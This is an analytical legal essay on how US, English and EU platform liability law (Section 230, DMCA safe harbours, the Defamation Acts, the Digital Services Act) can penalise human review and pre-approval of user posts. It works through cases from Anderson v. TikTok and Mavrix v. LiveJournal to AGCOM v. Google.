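Software chooses most of what people see on large platforms today. In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), a mother sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died copying a dangerous "challenge". The girl had not searched for it. According to the complaint, TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on her "For You Page", the feed the app assembles for each user. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived it.

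The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided that summer. The majority in that case described a platform's curated feed as its own "expressive product", which the First Amendment protects against government interference. The Third Circuit concluded that if the feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which covers only information from someone else.

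This inference is open to doubt. A newspaper's choice of which letters to print is protected expression too, and choosing among other people's words is what publishers ordinarily do. Congress barred courts from treating online services as publishers of those words. The selection of material in a feed can be expressive even when others provided the material. Justice Ain drew much the same inference in 1995, using a Supreme Court case on newspapers' freedom to choose their content as a reason to hold Prodigy responsible for what it carried.

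The Third Circuit limited its decision to recommendations that did not depend on a specific request from the user, and suggested that a search result might be different. It acknowledged that other appeals courts had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), for example, the Second Circuit held that using an algorithm to arrange and display users' content does not make a platform the author of that content.

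Huddleston (2026), in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, argues that the decision creates "a new moderator's dilemma". Platforms use algorithms to recommend videos, but also to find spam, flag predators and keep adult material away from children. If a platform loses its protection by using an algorithm, it must employ many more people, stop moderating some kinds of content, or stop recommending anything that might lead to a suit, such as posts about religion or dieting. Huddleston expects small platforms to suffer most. Many of the suits would probably fail on First Amendment grounds, but a small firm might not be able to afford to defend itself.

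This version of the dilemma seems to favour human moderators, because the legal risk attaches to software. Huddleston does not welcome that, because people are slower and the work can traumatise them. But the argument assumes that courts will extend *Anderson* from promoting videos to filtering them out. The decision concerned only promotion, and subsection (c)(2) still protects removal in good faith. The extension is plausible, though, because the Third Circuit described TikTok's expression as deciding what to include in the feed and what to exclude from it.

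A footnote in the Third Circuit's opinion comes closer to reviving the original problem. The Supreme Court had left open whether a feed is expressive if its algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. The Third Circuit noted that the answer may depend on whether the platform's own standards or preferences govern what the feed shows. If so, a platform that instructs its algorithm to demote dangerous stunts might be speaking for itself, while one that shows people more of whatever they watch might not be. People who review samples of a feed and correct the algorithm would then be supplying the kind of standards that remove Section 230 protection. No court has yet ruled this way.

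Those who welcome the result in *Anderson* argue that a platform should answer for its own choices. TikTok, not the user who made the video, chose to show it to a ten-year-old, and the girl's mother was not asking the court to make TikTok responsible for everything its users upload. McBrien (2024) takes this view in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group. McBrien finds the court's reasoning doubtful but thinks the outcome was right for claims that TikTok's own design caused the death. The Third Circuit quoted Justice Clarence Thomas, who complained that platforms claim their feeds as their own when they want constitutional protection but disclaim them when sued.

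How far this reply penalises review depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. A claim that a feed's design is dangerous for children does not depend on whether an employee saw a particular video and, if anything, encourages a platform to have people test the feed. But Judge Paul Matey, writing separately in *Anderson*, read Section 230 as protecting a platform for hosting a video but not for continuing to distribute and recommend it once the platform knows it could be harmful. The complaint alleged that TikTok knew other children had already died. The moral case for liability on such facts is strong, but under Matey's rule a moderator's report that a video looks dangerous would also be evidence against the platform if the video stayed up.

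The courts still disagree. In *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, Curley (2026) reports that two women were asking the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their suit over the role of Facebook's algorithms in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and that Meta was defending the circuit's existing reading of Section 230.

### The cost of getting out of court

Section 230 helps a small service most when it ends a case early. Thousands of plaintiffs, including state attorneys general and school districts, have sued Meta and other companies, claiming that their platforms addict and harm young people. The trial judge let some claims continue but held that Section 230 barred others, and Meta appealed immediately.

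On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. A defendant in a federal case must normally wait for the final judgment before appealing. One exception is for people who have a right not to face trial at all, such as some government officials. Meta claimed this right because Section 230 provides both that "no cause of action may be brought" and that "no liability may be imposed". The judges thought the overlap was probably deliberate repetition. They noted that Congress says so plainly when it wants to spare a defendant the trial itself, citing an antitrust law that mentions "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". They therefore held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

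In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope writes that services will now delete lawful posts to avoid years of litigation. Cope notes that the full court in *Roommates.com* interpreted Section 230 as protecting websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles", a passage the 2026 panel did not discuss. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal was the law's main benefit.

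That headline overstates the change. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230, and they can still permit an early appeal, although the judge in Meta's litigation had refused permission to appeal an earlier ruling. A service can no longer appeal immediately as of right when a judge declines to dismiss. Early appeals also delay cases that turn out to be justified, and the Ninth Circuit warned that defendants can use them to burden the other side. *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), by EPIC, which had supported the plaintiffs, presents the ruling as a blow to the technology giants.

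The cost could still be considerable. A service that faced 20 suits a year and got each dismissed early for $15,000, the low end of Engine's estimate, would spend $300,000. If judges let two of the 20 go forward, and each cost $300,000 to defend to the end, the total would rise to $870,000, even if the service won both. An early appeal would save some of that money only if it succeeded, and it would add its own cost.

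The ruling applies equally to services that review posts and services that do not, so it does not restore the Prodigy penalty. But it may be a greater burden for services that do more to users' material. A site that passively hosts posts has a simple argument for dismissal, while one that selects, edits or promotes them is more likely to face a factual dispute about what it contributed, which takes longer to resolve.

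Cremers was able to appeal before trial under a California law against suits meant to silence people. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Hear Early Appeal in Speech Rights Case* (2025) reports that the full Ninth Circuit abolished such appeals in October 2025, overruling that part of *Batzel*. The holding on selection and editing still stands, but a hobbyist who lost at the first stage today would have to see the whole case through, or get special permission, before an appeals court could apply it.

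### English law

English law wrote Prodigy's problem into statute and later partly corrected it. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to anyone who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and did not know or have reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. The Act defines an "editor" as anyone with editorial or equivalent responsibility for the content of the statement "or the decision to publish it".

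A firm whose employee must approve each post before it appears seems to fit that definition, because the employee decides whether to publish, so the firm could lose the defence as an editor. A firm that only runs the system on which others post, and has no effective control over them, does not fit the definition. It must still show that it took reasonable care, which may be difficult if it never looks at any posts. A firm therefore has to check enough to be careful without checking so much that it becomes an editor, and the Act gives little guidance on how much checking that is.

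Knowledge can also defeat the defence. In *Godfrey v. Demon Internet* (1999), an internet provider lost the defence because it left a forged message up after the victim complained, even though it had not written or edited the message.

Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 added a separate defence for website operators in England and Wales. The operator must show that it did not post the statement. The claimant can defeat the defence by proving that the operator acted with malice. The claimant can also defeat it by proving that they could not identify the poster and complained to the operator, but did not get the response that regulations require. Those regulations generally give the operator 48 hours to pass the complaint to the poster. Section 5(12) provides that the defence is not defeated "by reason only of the fact that the operator of the website moderates" what others post.

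This reverses the logic of *Stratton Oakmont* more narrowly than Section 230 does. An English operator can moderate without losing the defence, but it needs someone to handle complaints, which an American operator can usually ignore. Because of the word "only", a claimant could also argue that a moderator who rewrote a post did more than moderate it. Australian law gives media companies less protection, since Australia's High Court held in *Fairfax Media v. Voller* (2021) that they can be publishers of readers' comments on their Facebook pages.

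The 2013 Act kept the 1996 definitions of author, editor and publisher. Its section 10 bars defamation suits against anyone else unless it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of those three. An operator that approves posts in advance can therefore rely on section 5(12) for one defence and still risk losing the protection of section 10, because its moderator's decision to publish may make it an editor.

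## Pre-approval of user posts in United States copyright law

Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, so an American website that publishes a user's pirated photograph usually relies on Section 512(c), a safe harbour that Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Like the EU's hosting exemption, this protection depends partly on what the firm knows. It also depends on who caused the material to appear and how much control the firm has over its users, so a moderator who approves posts in advance can endanger it in several ways.

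### The conditions of the safe harbour

Section 512(c) protects a service from paying damages for infringing material that it stores "at the direction of a user". The service must also meet three main conditions:

- It does not know that the specific material infringes copyright (actual knowledge) or know of facts that make the infringement apparent (red-flag knowledge). If it learns either, it must remove the material promptly.
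- It does not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the "right and ability to control".
- It promptly removes material when a copyright owner sends a valid takedown notice.

Judge José Cabranes explained the two kinds of knowledge in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012). A service has actual knowledge if it believes that a particular item infringes. It has red-flag knowledge if it is aware of facts that would make the infringement of that item obvious to a reasonable person, whatever the service concluded. Knowing that a site contains a lot of pirated material does not count as either kind of knowledge.

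A reviewer who recognises a pirated photograph and deletes it does the firm no harm, because prompt removal preserves the safe harbour. The firm is at risk when reviewers approve infringing posts. Under Section 512(m), protection cannot depend on whether a service monitors its users, so a website whose operator reviews no posts can keep the safe harbour if the operator answers takedown notices and meets the other conditions.

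As with Section 230, a service that loses this protection can still win its case. If it is found liable, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work it willfully infringed, even if the copyright owner cannot prove a specific loss.

### The queue at Oh No They Didn't

LiveJournal hosts online "communities" that users create and run. The most popular by far was Oh No They Didn't (ONTD), a celebrity gossip community with 52 million page views a month in 2010. Volunteers ran it on their own until that year, when LiveJournal decided to earn advertising revenue from it and hired one of them, Brendan Delzer, to lead it full time.

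Users sent their posts to a queue that the public could not see. A team of nine moderators, six "maintainers" and one owner reviewed the posts and published about a third. The team screened for pornography, harassment and copyright infringement, but also rejected posts that were not new or exciting enough. Under the community's rules, users were to include pictures in their posts and "not simply refer us off to another site for the goods".

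Mavrix is an agency that photographs celebrities in tropical places and sells the pictures to magazines. Between 2010 and 2014, seven ONTD posts contained 20 of its photographs, including some that seemed to show Beyoncé was pregnant. Mavrix sued LiveJournal without first sending a takedown notice, and LiveJournal then removed the posts. Goldman (2014), in *LiveJournal Wins 512(c) Safe Harbor Ruling For Celebrity Gossip Blog*, questioned why Mavrix had sued. Seven notices would probably have got the photographs removed for much less money. Still, a takedown notice does little for someone selling a scoop, because magazines will not pay much for pictures that gossip readers have already seen.

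In *Mavrix Photographs LLC v. LiveJournal, Inc.* (2014), a judge in the Central District of California ruled for LiveJournal without a trial. Users had submitted the photographs, and the judge thought this was enough to show that LiveJournal stored them at users' direction.

### Whose decision was the approval?

The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Mavrix Photographs, LLC v. LiveJournal, Inc.* (2017). Judge Richard Paez, writing for the court, held that the trial judge had focused on the wrong event and should have considered how the photographs became accessible to the public. Submissions became public only after a moderator approved them. If the moderators were acting for LiveJournal, their approval might mean that LiveJournal, not the user, was responsible for the photographs being on the site.

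Paez decided that the ordinary law of agency should settle whether they were. An agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Agents do not have to be paid, so calling the moderators volunteers did not settle the matter. He examined three kinds of evidence:

- **Actual authority.** LiveJournal had given the moderators criteria for accepting posts and different levels of power to enforce them.
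- **Apparent authority.** A user whose post came down after a takedown notice had protested that "the moderators checked and approved my post". This suggested that users took a moderator's approval as the company's.
- **Control.** Delzer chose moderators, removed them for poor performance and recruited one in Europe to work while the others slept. But the volunteers could leave whenever they liked, and they could reject posts for reasons that were not in the rules.

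Even LiveJournal's witnesses disagreed about how the moderation team worked. A manager said Delzer had "elevated status" over the other moderators, while Delzer denied being their head. Paez concluded that reasonable jurors could find that the moderators were LiveJournal's agents, and left that question to the jury.

Prodigy had the same problem with its Board Leader, and a firm whose moderators are employees can hardly deny that they are its agents.

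Even if the moderators were agents, LiveJournal could keep the safe harbour if their work was "narrowly directed" at making users' posts accessible. Courts had already allowed services to convert videos into another format or have software do other technical work on them. They had also allowed some human screening. In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), for example, a property website kept its protection although an employee glanced at each photograph to check that it showed property and was not an obvious infringement.

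ONTD's moderators did much more than this, since they judged whether each post was interesting and rejected most of them. Paez asked the jury to decide whether such "extensive, manual, and substantive" work went beyond making posts accessible. Under this test, having a person review posts can count against the firm, and so can the amount of thought the reviewer gives them.

The court amended its opinion in August 2017. According to the law firm CDAS, the new version clarified that a website's use of automatic blocking software does not count against it. LiveJournal could therefore have software block everything from a source that had complained, as it did with one source, without adding to its legal risk, whereas having moderators consider the merits of each post might make it lose the safe harbour.

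### What the jury would have had to decide

The court also gave guidance on the remaining conditions. If the moderators were agents, LiveJournal would be responsible for what they knew. Delzer could not remember approving any of the seven posts, and LiveJournal had no way of finding out which moderator had. The trial judge had refused to make LiveJournal identify the moderators, because they had a constitutional interest in anonymity. Paez told the judge to reweigh that interest against Mavrix's need for the information, taking into account whether the moderators were LiveJournal's agents. Paez also told the judge to consider other ways for Mavrix to call them to give evidence.

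Some of the photographs had the address "Mavrixonline.com" printed on them. The jury would have to decide whether this made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. If it did, a moderator who saw the address would have had red-flag knowledge.

Every host can remove posts, and the DMCA requires it to remove some, so courts look for "something more" than that power when they assess control. Paez asked whether a process that rejected nearly two-thirds of submissions was enough. He told the jury to judge this by LiveJournal's general practices, not by how it had handled the 20 photographs. A case note on WILMap, a Stanford database of intermediary liability law, calls the opinion "somewhat confused" and says this point seems to conflict with other cases.

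The jury would also have to decide whether LiveJournal profited from infringement it could control. Advertisers paid according to how many people viewed ONTD, and Mavrix offered evidence that about 84% of ONTD posts contained infringing material. LiveJournal disputed that figure.

The Ninth Circuit left it to a trial to decide whether LiveJournal had lost the safe harbour and whether it was liable. There seems to be no published ruling on either question. When the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reviewed the law on control in *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, Inc.* (2025), it cited the Ninth Circuit's 2017 decision but no later verdict or judgment in the LiveJournal case.

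The website model helps explain why even an unresolved case could worry other firms. Suppose ONTD's moderators, who rejected two-thirds of submissions, were no more likely to reject a post because it infringed copyright. They would still have stopped two-thirds of the infringing posts, so review would raise LiveJournal's expected liability only if it more than tripled the chance of paying for each one that got through. But a site that keeps the safe harbour has almost no chance of paying for a post that nobody has complained about, so even a modest risk of losing the safe harbour could more than triple that chance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017) thought the decision might signal a narrowing of the immunity, though this does not show how firms responded.

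### A site that reviewed everything and kept its protection

A year later, the Ninth Circuit showed that a site can sometimes pre-approve posts without endangering its safe harbour. Joshua Lange was the only employee of Motherless, a site with over 12.6 million mostly pornographic pictures and videos. Lange and a contractor looked at every upload before it appeared, checking five still images from each video. Lange went through about 80 images a minute. He removed child pornography, bestiality and obviously pirated material, and otherwise followed the rule "anything legal stays".

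The film company Ventura found 33 clips from its films on the site and sued. In *Ventura Content, Ltd. v. Motherless, Inc.* (2018), Judge Andrew Kleinfeld held that users had directed the storage of the clips because Lange did not use his own judgment about what was worth hosting. Kleinfeld thought it "counterintuitive, to put it mildly" that Congress would withdraw protection from a site for screening out child pornography.

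Lange's review did not give him knowledge of the infringement either. A few clips had watermarks, but these named other websites, not Ventura. Kleinfeld also doubted that anyone could spot every infringing video in the few seconds Lange and the contractor gave each one.

Together, the two cases give a firm an odd incentive to review posts less carefully. A reviewer who spends less than a second on each image and rejects only what is obviously illegal does not endanger the safe harbour, but one who reads each post carefully and chooses the best might. In *Batzel*, the Section 230 case about the stolen-art newsletter, the Ninth Circuit refused to distinguish between screening out bad messages and selecting good ones. In copyright law, the court makes a similar distinction based on the reviewer's reasons. Moderators can reject posts for being illegal, but if they reject posts for being dull,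 the firm may have to defend its process before a jury.

It is less clear whether a site risks liability when its moderators check that posts are relevant. Kleinfeld remarked that if users flooded Motherless with videos of kittens playing with yarn, Lange might start judging whether uploads were pornographic enough, but he declined to speculate about that. *LoopNet* suggests that a quick check of a post's subject is safe.

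### The Vimeo litigation

The video-sharing site Vimeo generally let users publish videos without prior approval, and by 2012 they were adding about 43,000 a day. Employees then "liked" some of them, commented on them, or featured them on a "Staff Picks" channel. They also removed videos that broke the rules, often after software had flagged them. One tool searched for videos about as long as a typical television episode.

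Record companies affiliated with EMI sued in 2009 over videos that used their music without permission. Their first complaint listed 199 videos. In 2013, the trial judge divided these according to whether Vimeo's employees had interacted with them:

| Videos | Result in 2013 |
|---|---|
| 55 that employees had interacted with | Trial needed on what Vimeo knew |
| 144 others, with recordings from 1972 or later | Vimeo won |
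| 144 others, with recordings from before 1972 | Record companies won in part, because the judge thought the safe harbour did not cover such old recordings |

Apart from the complication about old recordings, this was close to a direct penalty for human review. Vimeo won without a trial on videos that its employees had not viewed, but had to defend itself over similar videos that they had. The judge later ruled for Vimeo on 17 more videos and let the record companies add 1,476 others to the case.

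In 2016, the Second Circuit removed most of that penalty in its first decision in *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*. It held that a service does not have red-flag knowledge just because an employee has watched some or all of a video containing a famous song. The record companies had to show that Vimeo's employees knew facts that would make the infringement obvious to an ordinary person with no special knowledge of music or copyright law.

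When the case returned to the trial court, 307 videos were still in dispute. Vimeo won on the 281 that employees had interacted with but not uploaded. Employees had uploaded the other 26 themselves, and the judge thought those needed a trial. The record companies set those 26 aside so they could appeal the ruling on the 281.

### Why Vimeo's employees did not know enough

In January 2025, the Second Circuit ruled for Vimeo on all 281 videos. Vimeo accepted that its employees knew the videos contained copyrighted music, but the record companies also had to prove that the employees knew facts making it obvious that the users had no licence and that the videos were not fair use.

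The record companies pointed to a Vimeo blog post that described music licensing as "confusing" and "painful". The judges replied that this did not show whether a particular user had obtained a licence, especially as Vimeo had begun selling music licences in 2011. EMI had also written to Vimeo in 2008 to object to EMI's music on the site, but EMI could have licensed that music afterwards, and some users said it had.

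Fair use was even harder for an employee to judge. Many of the videos were "lip-dubs", in which people mime to a song. The Second Circuit compared the question of whether they were fair use with the dispute over Andy Warhol's portrait of the singer Prince, which the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two in 2023. More than 40 law professors had supported the fair use argument in that case and about 18 had opposed it. The court thought that if experts disagreed so much, infringement could hardly be apparent to Vimeo's untrained staff.

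This reasoning protects firms with untrained reviewers better than firms with trained ones. The Second Circuit said that copyright owners can also prove red-flag knowledge by showing that an employee had expertise and knew facts that would make the infringement obvious to an expert. Teaching moderators copyright law might therefore improve their decisions but weaken the firm's defence. The effect is probably small, because even an expert usually cannot tell from a video whether its maker has a licence.

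The burden of proof also helps firms that review. The Second Circuit requires the copyright owner to prove that a service had disqualifying knowledge or control. In *Mavrix*, Paez required LiveJournal to establish every part of its defence, so the lack of any record of who had approved the photographs could hurt the company. Under the Second Circuit's rule, it would be more likely to hurt Mavrix. (The Ninth Circuit is not consistent about this, because Kleinfeld wrote in 2018 that the copyright owner must show knowledge.)

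### Promoting a video is not the same as approving it

The record companies also argued that Vimeo controlled what its users did, because its staff promoted videos they liked, demoted others and banned some kinds. The Second Circuit held that a service has the required control only if it exerts "substantial influence" over users' activities. Featuring a video on Staff Picks did not stop other users from posting whatever they wished. The bans were more intrusive, but Vimeo was entitled to avoid illegal material and to design a site that appealed to particular tastes.

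The judges also thought Vimeo's staff could have affected only a tiny share of the videos. Vimeo had 74 employees in 2012, and each would have had to watch about 580 new videos a day for the staff to see every upload.

Pre-approval is the main difference between the two cases. ONTD published a post only if a moderator chose it, while videos appeared on Vimeo whether or not an employee looked at them. The Second Circuit relied on this difference, noting that LiveJournal had reviewed every submission before publication and rejected most of them, which it said "arguably" amounted to substantial influence. The record companies also did not dispute on appeal that users had directed the storage of the 281 videos, so the court did not have to consider whether a reviewer's approval changes that.

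The ruling therefore gives a good deal of reassurance to firms that review posts after publication, but firms that approve posts in advance can rely on only part of it. Firms in this second group can still argue that a moderator who saw a photograph did not know whether the user had a licence, but not that users were free to post what they liked.

The emphasis on the small share of videos that staff affected could also hurt thorough reviewers. Vimeo's staff could look at only a small fraction of 15 million videos a year. On a forum with 50 posts a day, one diligent moderator might influence most of what appears, and the forum would have far less money to defend itself. The Second Circuit left open an argument that would help such a forum, which is that control over matters unrelated to infringement, such as whether a post is interesting, should not count at all.

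### What Congress wanted from human editors

Critics argue that *Mavrix* contradicts what Congress intended in 1998. At the time, Yahoo's employees compiled its web directory by visiting sites and deciding which to include. Yahoo worried that these visits might give it knowledge of pirated material on the sites and so disqualify it from the DMCA's separate safe harbour for links, Section 512(d).

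The House and Senate judiciary committees responded in their reports on the bill that "human judgment and editorial discretion" made directories valuable, according to *The Ninth Circuit's Erroneous Discouragement of Moderators in Mavrix v. LiveJournal*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project. They warned against applying the knowledge standard in a way that would discourage "directories which involve human intervention". The conference committee added in its final report that a service should not lose protection "solely because it engaged in a monitoring program".

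The project belongs to a technology trade association that had supported LiveJournal in court. The history it quotes is still strong evidence about knowledge, but weaker evidence about storage. Section 512(d) does not require a user to direct anything, so Congress could protect Yahoo's editors without deciding whether an editor's choice counts as a user's. Congress also put the condition about control in both safe harbours, and the passages about Yahoo do not show how much control is too much.

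WILMap's *Is Bad News for LiveJournal Bad News for the DMCA Safe Harbors* (2017) argues that a website that publishes a user's post is storing it at that user's direction, because submitting a post is a request to publish it. This is true even if the website ignores other users' requests. The article accepts the Ninth Circuit's use of agency law and says that a moderator's review can matter if it gives the company knowledge of a specific infringement. It argues only that approving a user's post should not make it the company's.

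This rule would be clear and would remove much of the penalty on pre-approval, but it could also protect businesses that Congress probably did not have in mind. A gossip magazine could invite photographs through its website, publish the best few and claim that it was storing them at users' direction. The same magazine would have been liable for printing Mavrix's pictures on paper, even if a reader had sent them in.

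The Second Circuit suggested perhaps the best defence of *Mavrix* when it explained why Congress included the condition about control. Congress did not want to make websites pay to check every upload. But a firm that already pays people to review uploads for its own commercial reasons can have them look for infringement too, at little extra cost. ONTD's moderators, for example, were already reading every post, so they would have needed only a moment to notice a photo agency's web address.

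This defence works better for watermarks than for the licensing and fair use questions in Vimeo's case, which a moderator could not answer quickly. It also depends on firms continuing to review posts. If the legal risk makes review unprofitable, a firm can publish every submission automatically and wait for takedown notices. Copyright owners would then lose even the imperfect screening they had. The Disruptive Competition Project notes that these owners have asked for the opposite, since they want websites to do more to prevent infringement.

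### The limits of not looking

A firm that stops reviewing user posts can still be found to have known about infringement, because courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge. In the leading case, Viacom and other companies sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips that appeared on the site between 2005 and 2008.

YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. Cabranes held that such estimates were not enough on their own, because they did not identify particular infringements. But some internal emails discussed particular clips. When one founder worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle, another suggested keeping it up until CNN's lawyers complained. A jury could conclude from such emails that YouTube knew about specific infringements, so the Second Circuit set aside the ruling in YouTube's favor and sent the case back.

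Those emails existed because somebody had looked at the clips, but the founders' knowledge would not have disqualified YouTube from the safe harbour if they had removed the clips promptly. YouTube's risk is easier to justify than LiveJournal's, which did not depend on anyone recognising an infringement.

The companies also argued that YouTube was willfully blind, meaning that it was aware of a high probability that something was true and consciously avoided confirming it. The DMCA does not mention willful blindness, but Cabranes held that the doctrine still applies to specific infringements. Under Section 512(m), however, courts cannot use it to impose a general duty to monitor.

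A website can decide in advance not to review any uploads, even if it knows many of its users are pirates. It takes a much greater risk if a user warns it that a particular upload is a pirated film and a manager tells the staff not to open it. In 2016, the Second Circuit rejected the claim that Vimeo had a general policy of willful blindness, although its employees had told a few users not to worry about using copyrighted music. The court reasoned that a duty to investigate every suspicion would largely defeat the purpose of Section 512(m).

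The doctrine does little to reduce the advantage of never reviewing posts. It mainly affects firms that already have a strong reason to suspect a particular post, and a firm with no reviewers will suspect fewer posts.

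## Knowledge and control in the European hosting exemption

In the United States, what a moderator notices rarely affects a host's liability for a defamatory post, but it can greatly affect liability for a pirated photograph. The European Union applies one exemption to both. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host from liability for almost any unlawful material its users store, including libels, listings for counterfeit goods and illegal gambling advertisements. Because this protection depends on what the host knows, a human reviewer can affect it in nearly every kind of case.

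The DSA has applied to all hosts since February 2024. Its hosting exemption comes almost word for word from Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. That directive governed the events in the recent judgments. According to *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, an analysis by the law firm Matheson, courts may well interpret the DSA in the same way because it keeps the directive's language about knowledge and control.

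### Neutral hosts and active ones

A host must play a neutral role, and it must also deal properly with any illegal item it learns about.

The directive describes a neutral role as one of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature", in which the host has neither knowledge of the stored material nor control over it. A host whose active role gives it knowledge or control of material cannot use the exemption for that material. Even a neutral host loses protection for a particular item if it knows the item is illegal and does not remove it promptly. In a claim for damages, the host need only have been aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

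For a firm with reviewers, losing neutrality is much worse than learning about one illegal post. Suppose a moderator at the consumer-advice website finds a post threatening to burn down a shop. The website keeps its protection if it deletes the post quickly. But if a court decides that the website plays an active role, quick deletion does not restore the exemption. The website must defend itself under ordinary law over all the posts that its active role affects, including ones nobody has complained about. It may still win, because it can contest fault, causation and illegality, as Matheson points out.

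The main early case on active roles was *L'Oréal v. eBay*, decided on 12 July 2011. L'Oréal, a cosmetics company, had sued eBay over goods that users sold in breach of its trademarks. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, held that eBay could store offers, set its terms, charge for the service and give customers general information without losing the exemption. But if eBay promoted sellers' offers or improved how those offers were presented, it played an active role and lost the exemption for them.

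On 22 June 2021, in *YouTube and Cyando*, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave platforms more freedom to use software. It held that a platform does not acquire specific knowledge of illegal videos just because it automatically indexes uploads, offers a search function and recommends videos based on users' profiles. It also held that a platform does not take an active role by using technology to detect illegal content.

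These decisions made automation look safe. As late as December 2025, *ECJ Russmedia ruling*, an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, advised that a host can offer extra features such as indexing and remain passive, as long as they are automated and involve no "editorial or curatorial intervention". Under that test, a platform could let software organise its users' posts but would risk losing the exemption if it asked an editor to do the same work.

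### Article 7 and what a reviewer has seen

The directive had no Good Samaritan rule, and the DSA added one in Article 7. A host does not lose the exemption "solely because" it investigates on its own initiative, diligently and in good faith, to find and remove illegal content. The same applies to measures it takes to comply with EU law or compatible national law. One of the DSA's explanatory recitals adds that courts should ignore such efforts when deciding whether a host is neutral.

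Article 7 therefore rejects much of the reasoning in the Prodigy case. Deleting some illegal posts does not make a European forum responsible for the ones it misses. But Prodigy also removed notes for bad taste, and the first part of Article 7 mentions only illegal content. Article 7 does not require a court to treat moderation for taste as neutral, though a court might do so anyway.

Article 7 also does not settle what happens once a reviewer has seen a particular item. It protects the decision to investigate, but the host must still act on what it finds. Another recital lists a host's own investigations as one way it can acquire actual knowledge. If the moderator opens the threat against the shop and approves it by mistake, the victim can argue that the illegality was apparent from that moment. A website with no reviewers would keep its protection until somebody complained.

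The penalty is smaller for the false post about subscription scams. A moderator cannot tell from the words whether a magazine publisher cheats its customers, so reading the post probably does not make the illegality apparent. *YouTube and Cyando* supports this, because the court held that a complaint must let the platform recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. It would be odd to expect more of a moderator without a complaint. Article 7 does not settle whether a firm is aware of something its reviewer looked at but did not take in.

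Unlike Section 230(c)(2), Article 7 gives a host no defence against users who object to a removal.

Article 8 bars EU countries from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what users store or to search for illegal activity. Countries may order a host to block specific material, but the limits on such orders favour software over human review. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed an order to remove posts identical or equivalent to one that a court had found defamatory. It did so because Facebook could find them with automated search tools and did not have to assess each post independently. An order that required people to judge which posts were defamatory would probably have been unlawful.

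### *AGCOM v. Google Ireland*

Italy bans all gambling advertising. In July 2022 its communications regulator, AGCOM, fined Google €750,000 over videos on five YouTube channels that belonged to a creator called Spike. There were 630 videos, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 27 November 2025* (Szpunar, 2025), which advises the Court of Justice on the case. Some of the videos invited viewers of any age to send in films of their own winnings, and Spike paid for the films he used.

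Spike belonged to the YouTube Partner Programme, under which Google shares advertising revenue with creators. Applicants need a certain number of subscribers and viewing hours. Google also reviews the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions, but it does not review every video. Google argued that it was still a passive host because creators join by accepting a standard contract. A regional court in Italy ruled for Google, and AGCOM appealed.

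On 16 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the exemption does not cover a platform that signs a revenue-sharing agreement with a creator and examines the channel in this way. The examination gives the platform "specific knowledge of the essential content of a set of videos", even if the platform has not watched everything and its purpose is to check that the creator follows its rules. The Italian court must still verify whether Google could reasonably have been unaware that Spike's channel was about gambling, according to the Court's press release *Multimedia platforms* (2026).

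The judgment does not establish whether employees or software examined Spike's channels, and the judges treated this as irrelevant. In the full text, which appears in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), a page on a German law firm's website, they wrote that an examination gives the platform knowledge "whether automated or carried out by natural persons". The ruling therefore disadvantages a platform that examines a channel by either method, and Google would have gained nothing by replacing any human reviewers with software.

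Whether a platform gains knowledge by examining a video seems to depend on why it does so. Software that reads a video's title to index it does not give the platform knowledge, according to *YouTube and Cyando*, but software that reads the same title to help choose a business partner does. The judges also said a platform does not lose the exemption just because it comes across an illegal video by chance, hears about one from a third party, or uses technology to detect them. If these made a platform lose its neutrality, the provision that protects hosts who promptly remove illegal material would be pointless. Google's examination was different because it went beyond the standard checks on all uploads and considered whether videos were original and of good quality.

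The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line, between looking for illegal material and looking for good material, in the Motherless and LiveJournal cases.

*AGCOM* could encourage platforms to examine their partners less. A platform that shared revenue with every creator who reached 1,000 subscribers, without looking at their channels, would avoid the examination on which the ruling depends. It could argue that it was still neutral, citing *L'Oréal*, under which a host may earn money from its service. It would be in a better legal position than Google while paying people to promote gambling. Advertisers would probably object to this, so Google has commercial reasons to keep its checks.

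There is also a good argument for the ruling. Google inspected Spike's channels before going into business with him and then took a share of the income, which makes it look less like a library and more like a broadcaster that buys programmes. Stopping the harm would also have taken little effort, because nobody needed legal training to see what the channels were about. In the Vimeo case, by contrast, employees would have had to work out whether each user had a music licence.

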